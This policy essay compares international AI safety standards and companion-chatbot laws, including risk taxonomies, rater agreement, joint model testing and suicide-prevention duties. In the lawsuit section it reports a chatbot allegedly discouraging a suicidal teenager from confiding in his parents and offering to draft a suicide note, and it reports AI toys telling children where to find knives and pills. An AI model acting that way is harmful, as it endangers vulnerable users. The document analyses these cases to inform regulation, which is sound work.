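Visible injury alone is not enough to win agreement on a safety code. In 1865, boilers on the steamship Sultana exploded and more than 1,500 people died, but the United States did not even fully investigate. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes explosions that killed many people and led to frequent demands for government action, which went largely unmet. Yet Fitch thought Britain had fewer boiler casualties than the United States. Engineers in Manchester had set up an inspection association in 1855, and insurers soon joined in, so private inspection may have prevented some of the accidents that a public code would have prevented.

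Leveson (1994) compared boilers with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. The comparison fits some AI products well. A robot arm that breaks a wrist causes a visible injury, and an installer can measure its force. A driverless car that hits a road worker leaves a damaged car and recorded data. Rules for these machines could win agreement in much the same way as the boiler code, particularly if companies faced different tests in every country.

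Chatbots meet fewer of the conditions. A user's depression may develop over months and have several causes, and the company's managers do not share the danger the way a factory owner with a boiler did. Testing is also harder, because a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and the company can replace the underlying model overnight, whereas a kettle that passes will behave much the same tomorrow. Regulators would need to repeat the tests after important changes rather than rely on a single certificate for the life of the product.

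The most capable models have no accident record, and boiler insurers faced a milder version of this problem. Fitch compared predicting the worst explosions to predicting earthquakes, and recommended paying for the best possible inspections instead of relying on an estimate. AI companies and governments could do the same, but boiler inspectors had the advantage of knowing which defects to look for. Engineers could also calculate the pressure at which a boiler would burst and allow only a fifth of it, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for a general-purpose model.

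Pressure to comply with AI safety standards could grow faster than the science behind them. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the view of Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, that international standards give companies credibility and access to markets and make them more "bankable". A hospital or a bank could refuse to buy an AI product without a recognised test report, as a retailer can with a kettle. But the report is useful only if the test is sound. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and its supporters are now building a testing system around it. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe.

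Metzger also warned in July 2026 that the world is more fragmented and that it is "much more difficult to reach consensus". This is one official's impression, but it deserves attention because his organisation depends on cooperation between rival countries. An ITU official at the same summit thought binding global rules for AI were practically unachievable in the current political climate, and another thought technical standards were the most practical place to start.

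The electrical scheme supports the second official's view, because the United States and China both take part in it. Its members started with products that engineers already knew how to test, and they could keep some of their national rules. Countries could begin the same way with AI in robots and vehicles, using shared tests and publishing where their national rules differ. They would have much less to put in a common test report for chatbots or the most capable models until researchers develop tests that regulators in rival countries trust.

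## How much existing AI safety rules overlap across countries

A common test report for chatbots would have to start from rules that rival countries already share. To find them, researchers have sorted laws, standards and company policies by the risks they cover and counted the matches. Governments and companies worry about many of the same subjects but agree much less on what a chatbot may say about each one, which testers need to know.

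### A count of 314 risks

The most detailed count of the risks named in AI rules is in Zeng and colleagues' *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). They read eight government documents line by line: the EU's AI Act and data protection law, five Chinese regulations and standards, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They also read 16 policies from nine AI developers on what customers may not do with their models. From these texts, they listed every risk mentioned, merged those that differed only in wording, and ended up with 314 specific risks in 45 categories. The harassment category, for example, contains 11, including bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

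The EU and Chinese documents each covered 23 of the 45 categories, and the American order covered 20. The study reports seven categories common to all three but names ten. Two of the ten concern privacy. The others are automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, discrimination, violations of particular rights, and other crimes.

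Of the risks on the shared list, only unsafe operation and regulated advice have much to do with injury. Violence, child sexual abuse and self-harm are missing, probably because of how governments write AI rules rather than because they disagree about whether children need protection. Criminal law already covers violence and child abuse, and Zeng and colleagues observe that government documents are often too general to mention a risk such as a chatbot promoting self-harm.

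The researchers grouped the company policies into 13 sets, which overlapped more on harm to people. All 13 covered harassment, other crimes and the two privacy categories. Child sexual abuse, content celebrating suffering, and paid sexual content were each missing from one set. Policies that covered the same category still differed in the details. For example, no company named more than six of the 11 kinds of harassment.

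Some categories appeared in only one government's rules. "Disrupting social order" appeared only in China's rules and in the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. Only the American order covered the disempowerment of workers, which no company policy mentioned. Zeng and colleagues also found that the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven of the 23 categories on the European list. Many of the 23 came from recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims.

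These figures are now out of date. Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, the EU has amended the AI Act, and China has turned its main technical document into a national standard. Anyone updating the count would also have to decide which rules to treat as American. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes California and other states passing AI laws while the federal government tries to override them.

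### Counts since 2024

Later counts use different categories and different countries, so they can't show whether the overlap has grown. For the United States and China, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) draws on more than 40 policy and company documents, read in the original languages. It compares how they treat risks such as unreliable systems and a lack of openness towards users, and recommends areas of overlap as subjects for talks. Because the study looked for promising topics, its results are a better guide to where talks could start than to how far apart the two countries are.

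*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count, but it leaves out both countries. It covers places that regulate powerful models without hosting the companies that build the most capable ones, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers read the original legal texts up to 30 July 2026 and looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents.

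Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provision in force. The EU and Brazil together accounted for 44 of the 85 binding provisions.

The results on testing matter most for a safety code. Twenty-one provisions called for safety testing, but most did not name a benchmark or specify what would count as failing. An inspector could not apply such provisions, so they are closer to principles than to a code. Schwab and colleagues also found 127 prohibitions, 56% of which did not specify who should notice a breach.

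Counting only binding law can also understate agreement. Japan has no binding AI rules in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's formally voluntary guidance would risk losing its licence.

Other researchers have used AI models to read far more documents than people could. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. The most common subjects were governance failures, security weaknesses and a lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* has since extended the work to over 1,000 documents. The map is useful for finding laws on a subject, but it is weak evidence of what the world agrees on, because most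 of the documents are American and the Initiative warns that the model tends to label documents as covering risks that they don't.

### China's standard beside an industry benchmark

Comparing two lists item by item shows more than these totals do. One is in China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025; State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Government bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei developed the standard. It lists 31 risks in a model's training data and answers.

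The other list comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous or illegal answers in 12 categories. Its drafters wanted to set a minimum for every model in every region, as a safety code would need to, and expected some companies to be stricter.

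| AILuminate hazard | Closest items in the Chinese standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Promoting violence; terrorism or extremism | Both name it |
| Sex-related crimes | Obscenity and pornography; other illegal content | The Chinese items are more general |
| Child sexual exploitation | Obscenity and pornography; other illegal content | Only AILuminate names children |
| Suicide and self-harm | Endangering someone's physical or mental health | Only AILuminate names self-harm |
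| Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Terrorism; national security; other illegal content | Only AILuminate names weapons |
| Nonviolent crimes | Other illegal content | The Chinese item is a catch-all |
| Hate | Ethnic hatred; nine kinds of discrimination | Both name it, with different limits |
| Defamation | Damage to reputation or honour | Both name it |
| Privacy | Privacy; personal information | Both name it |
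| Intellectual property | Infringing intellectual property | Both name it |
| Specialised advice | Inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine and finance | Related, but the tests differ |
| Sexual content | Obscenity and pornography | Both name it, but AILuminate treats it as optional |

Six of the 12 hazards have a direct match. Of the five that AILuminate classes as physical, only violence has one. Child sexual abuse, self-harm and weapons fall under broader Chinese items, so a generous count could raise the matches to 12. China can still ban content that the list doesn't name, because the catch-all item covers anything that Chinese law bans. A separate part of the standard requires services for minors to let guardians limit the minors' use. The shared core therefore plausibly includes violence, child abuse, self-harm and weapons, but drafters of a common code would have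 to add the last three to the Chinese list by name.

The biggest difference is in political content. The Chinese standard lists incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and content that undermines national unity or social stability. AILuminate has nothing equivalent, and Zeng and colleagues describe it as censorship when China pressures companies to avoid such content. CSET, which translated the standard, notes that the Chinese word for the subject, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so its translators had to choose between them.

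The two lists also weight risks differently in testing. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard. The Chinese standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 50 must cover each of the 17 risks listed under socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14, which include danger to someone's health. The standard is mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which helps to explain the weighting.

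A model passes only if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 20 on health (1%), so a model tested on the whole bank could give a harmful answer to every health question and still reach 90%. A health and safety code would need a separate pass mark for each serious hazard, as with driverless cars.

The Chinese test also requires a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, culture and history, so a company can't pass just by making its model avoid politics. Drafters of a code against injury could borrow this idea. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines would give no dangerous doses, but it also wouldn't help a parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed tablets.

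### Where matching categories divide

Several of the matches in the table are weaker than they look. AILuminate's rule on hate protects sensitive personal characteristics but allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, while the Chinese standard lists discrimination by occupation as a risk. An answer that insults lawyers could therefore pass under AILuminate and fail under the Chinese standard, even though both cover hate or discrimination.

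China's rules and AILuminate also differ on sexual content and defamation. China counts pornography as a risk for any service. AILuminate treats sexual content as dependent on context, so a company that sells an adult chatbot can leave that test out. On defamation, AILuminate rejects only provably false statements that are likely to damage a living person's reputation, and it allows false statements about people who died at least 25 years ago. China, by contrast, makes it a crime to insult dead national heroes.

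AILuminate and the Chinese standard have different rules for medical advice. AILuminate accepts an answer if it includes a suitable disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a doctor, and under its guidance, reviewers do not assess whether the advice is correct. The Chinese standard covers content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. A chatbot could therefore recommend a fatal dose, add "consult a professional", and satisfy AILuminate's rule on advice, although its other rules might catch some such answers. The right dose without a warning would fail that rule, but its accuracy would count in its favour under the Chinese standard. A common code should require both accuracy and a warning wherever wrong advice or a missing warning could injure someone.

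The lists also differ in who decides which answers are acceptable. AILuminate sets this out for each category. Under its self-harm rule, for example, a chatbot may give information about suicide but may not encourage it. Encouraging smoking doesn't break the rule, because smokers do not usually intend to hurt themselves. The Chinese standard mostly names the risk and requires each company to write its own criteria for recognising it, so two companies could apply the same item differently.

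### Do people judge the same answer alike?

People who agree on safety criteria could still disagree about how to apply them to real conversations. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early attempt to measure this disagreement by collecting safety ratings from people of different backgrounds. *SimBench* (2025) describes the larger part of the dataset, in which 173 people from the United States and India rated 990 conversations that users had designed to provoke a chatbot. On average, about 72 people answered each question.

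For one question, raters judged whether a chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and false information. In one example, the chatbot had only told the user that they didn't have to talk to it. The researchers found much more disagreement among a diverse group of raters, and that some demographic differences mattered more than others. They concluded that this challenges the usual practice of treating one label as the correct answer. But because the question combined every kind of harm, the answers cannot show whether people agree more about violence than about bias. The study also used an early chatbot.

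Newer studies look at narrower subjects. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared how 130 people with disabilities in the United States and 45 in India rated the same material for toxicity and for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The two groups' ratings differed sharply, and the Indian participants gave weight to the speaker's intent. Asking the people a rule is meant to protect is a good method, similar to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to choose raters from the groups most at risk. But 45 people are a small sample for a country as varied as India, and it is harder to agree on demeaning remarks than on instructions for hurting someone.

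Companies increasingly use AI models instead of people to rate answers, which can make people seem to agree more than they do. *StereoTales* (2026) asked people and 23 AI models to rate how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. On a typical stereotype, the AI models agreed with one another more than the people did. AILuminate also relies on AI evaluators, and people check a small share of the results. Its human raters must follow the written policy whatever their own beliefs. This is sensible for a test, but it means their agreement shows that the policy is clear without showing that they would have chosen it.

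AI raters disagree too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that several models gave similar safety ratings to answers about violence but differed on advice in regulated fields. Anthropic's Haiku rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot is the wrong source for it, while the other models were more lenient. AILuminate and the Chinese standard also use different tests for this kind of advice. Violence looks like an easier starting point for a common code than medical advice, although medical advice may affect far more users.

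A test can also make room for national differences. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had two people in each country check its questions independently. On one scale, they rated how closely a danger was tied to that country's laws, systems or circumstances, from 1 (it applied equally anywhere) to 5 (it had no equivalent abroad). Governments could use such a scale to sort questions for a common code, much as members of the electrical testing scheme combine a shared standard with published national differences. Governments would need many more than two people per country to make the ratings representative.

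### Joint tests by national institutes

Some governments have begun testing models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the group tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages. The group produced 6,000 newly translated prompts for the tests.

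Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that automated scoring gave broadly comparable results across the languages tested, with some exceptions, but that people who knew the languages found errors in the scores. A country that received only the automated results might therefore trust them too much. This is a practical reason to involve local testers, even if every country wants the same rule.

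Translating the same prompts shows whether a model behaves consistently in different languages, but not whether officials in Kenya and Japan would agree on which answers are unacceptable. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, which covered AI agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and cyberattacks. These subjects are useful to test, but they mostly fall outside a code against injury.

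The exercises still show laboratories how far they can rely on one another's methods, as peer assessment does for electrical goods. But the published lists of participants do not include the United States or China, where companies build the most capable models.

### What the public wants

Surveys find wide support for regulating AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate, and 87% wanted stronger laws against AI-generated misinformation.

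That last figure would be hard to turn into a rule. The Chinese standard lists "false and harmful information" under the same heading as harm to the national image, while many people elsewhere would object to a government deciding which political claims are false. Respondents also did not have to choose between safety and cost, or decide how often a chatbot may fail. Their answers give governments a reason to begin negotiating, but don't help them set an acceptable failure rate.

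People also differ over who should make the rules. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. People might resist a code that looked like the work of any one of these powers, even if they would accept its contents. That is a good reason to draft it through a body that all three already use.

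### Why a count can mislead

The number of matches depends heavily on how researchers divide a subject into risks. Zeng and colleagues created 60 of their 314 risks by combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, and another 72 by combining privacy violations with types of personal data. Two countries that fully banned both would share 132 risks, or 42% of the list, from those two subjects alone. Violence, hate, sexual content, harm to children and self-harm together make up only 79.

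The measured overlap also depends on which list is used for comparison. Schwab and colleagues compared the prohibitions they found with two sets of proposed "red lines", or things AI must never do. One set matched 54% of the prohibitions and the other 43%, mainly because only the first had a category for human rights and justice. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) matches the categories of TC260, the committee responsible for China's standard, to only four of its own, because the others had no clear equivalent. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) puts off comparing the AI Act with existing risk lists. It argues that the choice of list and the level of detail would be arbitrary without first establishing which risks the law itself covers.

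When a framework leaves out a risk, that is also only weak evidence of disagreement. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that when researchers checked a collection of AI risk frameworks against 23 kinds of risk, the average framework mentioned 34% of them and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%. The risks missing from a framework were not necessarily considered and rejected.

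Rules that share a label may have little else in common. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates rules out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own initiative. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-copying and a way to shut the system down immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice defines when companies should not proceed. A researcher could count this as agreement among four governments even though a company could meet one of these standards and fail the other three.

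The lists are not independent of one another either. Schwab and colleagues trace much of the similar wording to a small set of international documents, and a Chilean expert told them that the government's AI bill closely followed the EU's AI Act. Zeng and colleagues found that the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's generative AI regulation, as expected, since both companies have to comply with it. MLCommons compared an earlier version of its hazard list with 17 others and found similar categories, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). Copying can help a code to spread, as it did when American states adopted the boiler code, but it is little evidence of whether people with different values would have chosen the same rules independently.

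Comparing verdicts would be a better test than comparing lists. Two regulators could each review the same 1,000 chatbot answers and mark them as passes or failures. Even then, the share of matching verdicts could mislead, because most answers are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that each regulator rejects 50 answers, and that 20 of these are the same. They agree on 940 of the 1,000 answers, or 94%. But two regulators who each rejected 50 at random would agree on about 90.5%. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

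kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. The two regulators would agree on only 20 of the 80 answers that at least one of them rejected, even though their rules would seem almost the same.

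## Rules to protect the health of chatbot users

A common safety code is harder to agree on for companion chatbots than for robots or cars, because the injuries are mostly psychological, people dispute their causes, and the product is conversation, which governments restrict for many reasons besides health. Yet New York, California and China all adopted rules for these chatbots between May 2025 and April 2026, and some of the duties they impose are almost identical.

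### The deaths that led to the laws

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. According to Colorado Politics' *As parents claim some AI chatbots encourage teen suicide* (2026), her mother learned two years later that Juliana had been telling a chatbot she wanted to die. Sewell Setzer, whose mother brought the Florida case on whether a chatbot is a product, died in 2024. Adam Raine of California died at 16 in April 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT, which he had first used for help with his maths homework. His father says ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents how he felt and offered to draft a suicide note, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide* (2026).

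Many families have sued chatbot companies. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) finds that case after case makes the same central allegation, that the company's system detected a user in crisis and the company failed to act. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If both claims are true, repeated referrals did not protect him, and referrals are the main thing most of the new laws require.

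The lawsuits have established little about cause, and the Setzer case ended in a settlement before trial. Chatbots are so common that some teenagers who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it contributed. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. The conversations quoted in the lawsuits are stronger evidence than chatbot use alone because they record the chatbot's replies, but they come from the worst cases and can't show how often such replies occur.

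OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people in distress may turn to it for help. But the quality of its replies matters, because if only 1 in 100 of those people received a dangerous answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

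### The rules in force

New York's chatbot law has applied since 5 November 2025, and California's first, SB 243, since 1 January 2026. Hawaii's is also in force. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists nine more that start in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

China published draft rules in December 2025 and final measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The European Union has no law specifically for companion chatbots, but its AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and bans systems that exploit someone's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm.

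The table below compares the AI Act with the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025), the New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

| Duty | California (SB 243) | New York | China | EU (AI Act) | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
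| Say that it is a machine | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start, at most once a day | To all users | Unless it is obvious | Close match |
| Respond to suicidal statements | Refer the user to crisis services; publish the protocol | Detect and refer | Offer help; contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is at risk | No specific duty | Outside the EU, helping the user matches; contacting others rests on values |
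| Interrupt long use | Every 3 hours, for known minors | Every 3 hours | Every 2 hours | No specific duty | Outside the EU, mostly a difference in number |
| Protect minors | Reasonable measures against sexual images and urging sexual conduct | No special rules | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent under 14 for other companions | Ban on harmful exploitation of age | Rests on values |
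| Report to authorities | Yearly, from July 2027 | None | Safety assessment before launch, after major changes and above set user numbers | None specific to companions | Different in kind |
| Penalty | Injured users can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 200,000 yuan; suspension of the service | For failing to disclose, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Different amounts and enforcers |

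California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes it as the first American law to require independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, along with yearly risk assessments. Companies must also offer parental controls and tell parents when a child turns off safety settings. New California laws normally take effect the following January.

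Congress may replace some of these rules. The GUARD Act, which would require age checks and ban minors from companion chatbots, passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026 and, as of May, was awaiting a vote by the full Senate. A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies more on parental controls and consent. Chatlani reports in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* that President Trump also signed an order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws.

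### Duties that match or differ only in number

Disclosing that a chatbot is not human is the easiest duty to agree on. People who think deception is wrong and people who worry about dependence can both support it, and companies can accept it because it costs them very little. All 12 American state laws require it. Washington's is stricter because it also requires companies to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human.

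All 12 also require a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. China has a similar requirement with two stages. If a user shows extreme distress, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the company must provide assistance and contact someone.

Reminders differ mainly in their timing. During a five-hour conversation, a user in China would see reminders after two hours and four hours. A user in New York would see one at the start and one after three hours. In California, SB 243 guarantees a child one reminder, after three hours, and an adult none. New York's notice only has to state that the user is not talking to a human, while California's must also suggest a break. A code could easily set a common interval, but even China's two-hour interval would miss someone who talks to a chatbot for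 90 minutes every night for a year.

The laws also cover different products. New York's law covers only chatbots that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue, so a company might avoid it by removing the unprompted questions. Five states, including Colorado, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. China excludes study and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. That condition matters because people can start confiding in a chatbot they first used for homework, as Adam Raine did with ChatGPT.

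This similarity is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. Colorado's sponsors modelled their bill on California's law and on proposals in other states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. China's drafters published their text after New York and California had passed their laws, so they could have borrowed from those laws. Still, Chinese officials had no need to please American voters or courts, and they kept these duties in a text that otherwise reflects very different politics.

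### Where values decide

China's measures place the same kind of political prohibitions on companion chatbots as its other AI rules do, including a ban on promoting "historical nihilism" (roughly, accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's). These prohibitions have nothing to do with health, so a common code could leave them out without weakening its protection against self-harm. Each country could keep its own political rules in other laws.

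Sexual content is harder to separate from health. China prohibits obscene and pornographic content for everyone. SB 243 protects only users the company knows are minors, and only from sexual images and from being told they should engage in sexual conduct. People who object to pornography at any age and people who only want to protect children could agree on the rule for minors. They would still disagree about adult chatbots, and about whether a 17-year-old should be able to ask a chatbot about sex.

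Whether children get the extra protections for minors depends largely on how hard companies must try to find out users' ages. Under SB 243, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth year gets none of these protections unless the company learns that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia will require companies to estimate ages by commercially reasonable methods, although Georgia limits this duty to services with a sufficient risk of sexually explicit content. China requires effective measures to identify minors. Stricter rules protect more children but also require companies to collect more information about all users.

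Rules on involving parents raise a different disagreement. Chinese companies must let guardians see a summary of a child's use, receive safety alerts and block particular characters. In California, an April version of SB 1119 gave companies 24 hours to notify a parent with a linked account after a child expressed suicidal thoughts. Another version set a 12-hour limit, according to a California Legislature analysis. The number of hours is easier to negotiate than whether parents should always be told, because a teenager may be in distress about abuse at home or about a sexuality that the parents would punish. A rule could include an exception for such cases, but somebody would have to decide when it applied.

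China's rule covers adults too. When they register, users must give information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, and the company must call that person if the user's life is clearly at risk. An adult in New York or California would receive a hotline number and could choose whether to call it.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University in Shanghai sees a broader contrast in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares the two American laws with China's draft. In Xin's account, American law treats the chatbot as a neutral tool and the user as capable of choosing, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable members of families and communities. China's draft therefore forbids companies to make replacing social contact or encouraging addiction a goal of the service.

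The history of SB 243 supports Xin's reading. The bill's first version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages people to keep coming back. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and legislators dropped the provision. They also dropped independent audits, which business groups opposed as expensive.

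But the contrast has weakened since then. Many of the newer state laws require reasonable measures against manipulation, emotional dependence and rewards that keep minors talking, and SB 1119 brought back audits. China removed some of its draft's more intrusive rules, including a ban on chatbots that imitate an elderly user's relatives. But it became stricter about children, prohibiting virtual partners and relatives for all minors in the final text, where the draft would have allowed emotional companions with a guardian's consent.

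### AI toys

California and the EU chose very different rules to address the same concern about children's health. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) mentions AI plush toys that explained how to light matches, told children where to find knives and pills, and discussed sexually explicit topics. California responded with SB 867, a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16.

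The EU's toy safety regulation, adopted in 2025, allows such toys but requires manufacturers to assess them before sale. Bureau Veritas, a testing company, explains that the assessment of digitally connected toys should cover health risks, including risks to mental health, "where appropriate". The regulation covers toys intended for children under 14. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it will apply only from 1 August 2030 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), when California's four-year ban will be nearly over.

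Legislators could compromise on an age midway between the two limits. The choice between a ban and an assessment depends on how cautious people want to be while evidence is scarce, which regulators also disagree about for new chemicals. A ban is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to find the chatbot in the toy. The European rule could allow a toy that helps a child practise reading, but manufacturers have no agreed test for harm to a child's mental health comparable to the cylinder used to test for small parts.

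Neither approach covers every way a child can talk to a chatbot. A nine-year-old in California will not be able to buy a new talking bear with a companion chatbot inside, but may still be able to use a similar chatbot on a parent's phone. For children who do, SB 1119 will matter more than the toy ban.

### What studies show about heavy use

In one of the larger trials, published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. After four weeks, participants who had used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

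This finding supports the concern behind the reminders, but it does not show that long use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. Average use was only about five minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who talks for five hours, and none about children.

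Chatbots may also benefit users. In another 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, considerably more than in those on the waiting list. But researchers watched for dangerous conversations and could step in, and companion apps may lack this safeguard. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting the treatment, which can make it look more effective than it is.

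Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. Their answers are still a good reason to test a crisis rule before assuming that less contact with a chatbot is always safer.

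According to a committee analysis of a 2026 California bill, the full effects of children turning to AI instead of people are unknown. Legislators can still reasonably act before scientists know the size of the effect, especially when a rule imposes little burden, but they have less reason to be confident about which rule to choose.

### Do the required measures work?

The laws require measures such as a reminder every few hours, a hotline notice or a message to a parent, based on reasonable guesses about what should help. There appears to be no published trial showing that any of these measures reduces self-harm among companion chatbot users.

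Detecting suicide risk is the weakest point of these rules. Wrigley and Hanson, in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, note that several states require evidence-based methods, although no method is widely accepted or consistently accurate outside clinical settings. Language models often recognise explicit statements about suicide but frequently miss subtler ones. A company could therefore pass a test made up of explicit statements while its chatbot misses many of the people the law is meant to protect.

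Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because few users are in crisis in any given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with explicit signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented, but OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% gives a realistic starting point. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are in crisis, and the detector finds 1,350 of them.
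- 998,500 are not, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.
- The share of alerts that are correct is 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985), or about 12%.

Seven out of eight alerts would be wrong. That is tolerable if the alert only displays a hotline number, since a person who doesn't need it loses a few seconds. It is much less tolerable if the company calls a parent or an employer listed as an emergency contact. A code should therefore require stronger evidence for stronger interventions, as China's two stages partly do.

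From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, but this number will not show whether the measures help. It could rise because detection improved, because more users were in crisis, or because the software became oversensitive. Companies would learn more by testing different messages on randomly chosen users and measuring, with consent, how many sought help. Researchers could also compare states where the rules are already in force with states where they begin in 2027, but deaths alone would be an unreliable measure because so few users die by suicide.

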